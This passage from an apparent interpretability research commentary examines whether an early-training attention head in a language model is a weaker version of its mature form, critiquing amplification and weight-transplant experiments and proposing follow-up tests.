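where v_second is the vector it reads from the second mention and v_other is the average of what it reads everywhere else. Multiplying the output by 16 raises the first weight to 0.14 and the second to about 15.9. To reach the mature weight of 0.93 on the second mention, the factor would have to be about 106, and everything else that the head reads would be multiplied by 106 as well.

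By contrast, a head that did the right computation too weakly would already attend mostly to the second mention and write in the right direction, so scaling it would mainly increase the useful part of its output.

Dahiya and Blondin conclude that the early head is not a smaller version of the mature one. This seems right, but the attention figures support it better than the amplification test does. The head's direct effect on the repeated name's score is about 180 times larger at the end of training, so even an exact scaled-down copy of the mature head would have fallen far short when amplified by a factor of 16. The logit difference also rose with every increase in the factor. If it kept rising at the average rate, the two names would have equal logits at a factor of a little over 50, unless an output that large disrupted the later layers first.

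The experiment therefore shows only that amplifying the head by a factor of up to 16 doesn't correct the preference in the two models tested. The head may still be important, and the finished model does depend on it heavily. Some of the head's matrices might also already be able to turn the second mention into a useful output if the head attended to it.

The transplant rules out the explanation that boosting failed because another component was the bottleneck, as in the "and" arrangement, where a second head limits the margin. Changing only one head's weights made the early model prefer the right name, so the rest of the network could already use a suppressing signal and lacked only the signal. But the transplanted weights contain what the head learned over many more training steps, so their success is no evidence that the early head had a dormant ability.

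Because all of the head's matrices moved together, the transplant doesn't show which of them mattered. The head's development suggests that its attention changed first. By step 3,000, attention to the second mention had jumped from 0.9% to 85%, but the direct effect on the repeated name's score was only −1.34. By step 5,000, attention had fallen to 69%, while the effect had grown to −4.59. (Part of this growth may reflect a general increase in the size of the model's vectors.)

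So at step 3,000, the head looks much more like one that does the right computation too weakly. Amplifying it then would show whether amplification can detect such a head. Forcing it to attend to the second mention at step 2,000 would test whether its other matrices already work.

The same comparison could help explain why Park and colleagues got mixed results when they amplified heads from reasoning training in the original model. If transplanting the trained heads' weights helped where amplifying the original heads had not, the original heads probably hadn't yet learned the computation.
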